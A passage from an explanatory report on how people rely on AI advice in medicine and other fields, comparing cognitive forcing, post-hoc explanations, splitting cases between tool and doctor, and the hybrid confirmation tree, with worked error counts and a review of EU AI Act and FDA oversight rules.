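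The participants were also lay people who learned after each case whether they had been right. A doctor who rarely gets such feedback may take longer to learn how far to trust the figure. The figure can also mislead if the new patient differs from past ones in a way the groups don't capture. The tree that defined the groups distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time.

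### Judging first and slowing down

A doctor who sees the advice first may interpret the X-ray to fit it. Recording a judgement before seeing the advice is meant to prevent this, and in the dermatology study wrong advice did more harm when people saw it first. But a first judgement is weak protection when people are unsure of it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people classified 15 cases alone and were right 53% of the time. They then saw predictions from an AI that was right on 12 cases. Accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on all three it got wrong, including two that most people had classified correctly on their own.

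People can also stick to a wrong first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets in which people made decisions with and without AI advice. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time. The AI correctly contradicted the person in 21% of all cases and wrongly did so in 13%, so people ended up wrong in about 14% of all cases by ignoring good advice and in fewer than 3% by following bad advice. In settings like these, a remedy that makes people more reluctant to change their answers would target the smaller source of error.

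Asking for a judgement first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, habitual decisions to make people think. Buçinca and colleagues studied such methods in 2021. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a 30-second wait before the advice appears, and suggest showing several recommendations instead of one. Fok and Weld describe a version in which the AI presents evidence for and against each option without recommending any.

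*Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Cognitive forcing seems to change how readily people accept advice more than how well they judge it, so it helps only where they accept too much. It also takes time and effort. A 30-second wait on each of 100 X-rays adds 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, and the radiologist may spend the wait doing something else.

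### Keeping post-hoc explanations, with safeguards

Hatherley and colleagues rely on these methods when they defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They accept that explanations can cause overreliance but regard this as a risk to manage. In the lung lesion experiment they cite, radiologists with heatmaps were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so they did not improve just by accepting more advice.

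Hatherley and colleagues also describe a use for explanations outside the single decision. A doctor who has to justify a treatment can combine an explanation of the score with what the paper calls an institutional explanation, which covers how the developer designed the tool, what the developer did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust the tool. The paper also asks why critics hold software to a higher standard than human experts, who also give biased and overconfident reasons.

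One answer is that a hospital chooses whether to add a heatmap, so the relevant comparison is with the same tool without it, however flawed human reasons may be. Hatherley and colleagues list studies in which explanations increased automation bias, and one in which uninformative explanations produced as much self-reported trust as real ones. They say that explanations are not a "silver bullet" and call for thorough training, regular practice and monitoring of tools after release. Their argument justifies testing explanations in a particular hospital, but not assuming that they will reduce errors there.

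### Giving some cases to the tool or the person alone

A hospital can avoid some bad reactions to the AI's advice by not having a person and the AI decide every case together. Fok and Weld compare this with a camera's automatic exposure. Automatic exposure usually works, but experienced photographers turn it off for snowy landscapes because they know it fails there.

The tool described earlier is 98% confident on 800 of 1,000 X-rays and gets 16 of them wrong. It is 58% confident on the other 200 and gets 84 wrong, so it makes 100 errors on its own. If the tool decides the first group alone and a doctor reads the second without advice and gets 20% wrong, the total is 16 + 40 = 56 errors. The low-confidence X-rays may be hard for the doctor too, but this division still produces fewer errors than the tool alone as long as the doctor gets fewer than 84 of the 200 wrong.

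Cohen and colleagues tried a similar rule on their visual puzzles. It accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave it a much higher probability than the next best answer, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. With this rule, 69.5% of the answers were right, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. But the researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so nobody has shown that it would do as well with new people and puzzles. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, while the share of its wrong answers that were corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%.

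The new risk is that nobody reviews the AI's most confident errors. In the X-ray example, the 16 errors would go into patients' records unchecked, and a fault that made the tool confidently wrong on images from a new kind of scanner could go unnoticed for months. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors read a random sample of the X-rays that the tool decides alone.

### Combining independent judgements

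Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The method is meant to reduce both overreliance and underreliance, because nobody has to judge whether the AI is right. It also avoids errors from misread explanations, because it doesn't show any.

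The 10 datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. They cover skin cancer, lesions found during colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, predictions of rearrest, and reviews of beers, books and hotels. For each case, Berger and colleagues combined the AI's answer with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people, then compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

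The hybrid method was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also did better than people who had received explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two, and worse in three. Those three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, at which people alone were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's decision was little better than chance.

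The method gained 10.4 points over advice when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. With these figures, it would do worse than advice if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. The loss occurs because people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI even when they work independently. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

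The worked example shows the same pattern. Doctors alone are wrong in 155 of the 850 cases where the tool is right and 45 of the 150 where it is wrong. If the second doctor is equally likely to be wrong in each group, the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 cases is:

| Method | Tool right | Tool wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with advice | 42.5 | 75 | 117.5 |
| Doctor with advice and explanation | 37.4 | 79.5 | 116.9 |
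| Hybrid method | 28.3 | 76.5 | 104.8 |

The second doctor decides 260 cases and gets about 23% of them wrong. If X-rays that mislead the first doctor also tend to mislead the second, this error rate will be higher. At about 28%, the advantage over advice with explanations disappears.

The main drawback of the hybrid method is the extra work, since a second person was needed in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues suggest that junior doctors make the first judgement and senior doctors settle the disagreements. The least accurate third of participants gained the most from the method, 8 points more than from advice. But when the second person came from that third, participants at every level did worse than with advice. The hybrid method also used more human time than advice did, so some of the gain may come from simply having a second person.

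The results are calculations from existing data, and nobody in these datasets worked under the hybrid rule. A doctor who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may take less care. The method works only for questions with a few fixed answers, so it can't combine two treatment plans. It also gives the doctor no way to tell the AI about a chest drain that explains its score.

### What the law requires

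The law limits which of these remedies a hospital, bank or court can use. The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, lending and justice. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions made using these systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

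According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the second to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties but applies only to high-risk systems.

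Neither article requires evidence that the human layer catches errors. Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, but sets no test or maximum error rate for their decisions. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if people accept most wrong advice, but the article gives no way to measure this. Its most concrete rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 doesn't require a human decision in every case, so it wouldn't automatically rule out letting a tool decide some cases alone, provided someone can monitor and override it.

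An explanation under Article 86 goes to the affected person after the decision, so it can correct an error only if that person contests the decision. In the talk Jessica summarises, Luxburg doubts that a right to explanation achieves much when the company has a reason to hide how it decided. Explanation methods disagree, so a lender could pick an explanation that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what matters.

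In the United States, the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support has a similar gap. The exemption from the medical device rules depends partly on whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but developers don't have to show that professionals do review it, or that they reject wrong recommendations when they do. A tool could meet this condition with an explanation that makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. A tool used in the hybrid method would probably fail it, because doctors never see a recommendation and so can't review its basis.
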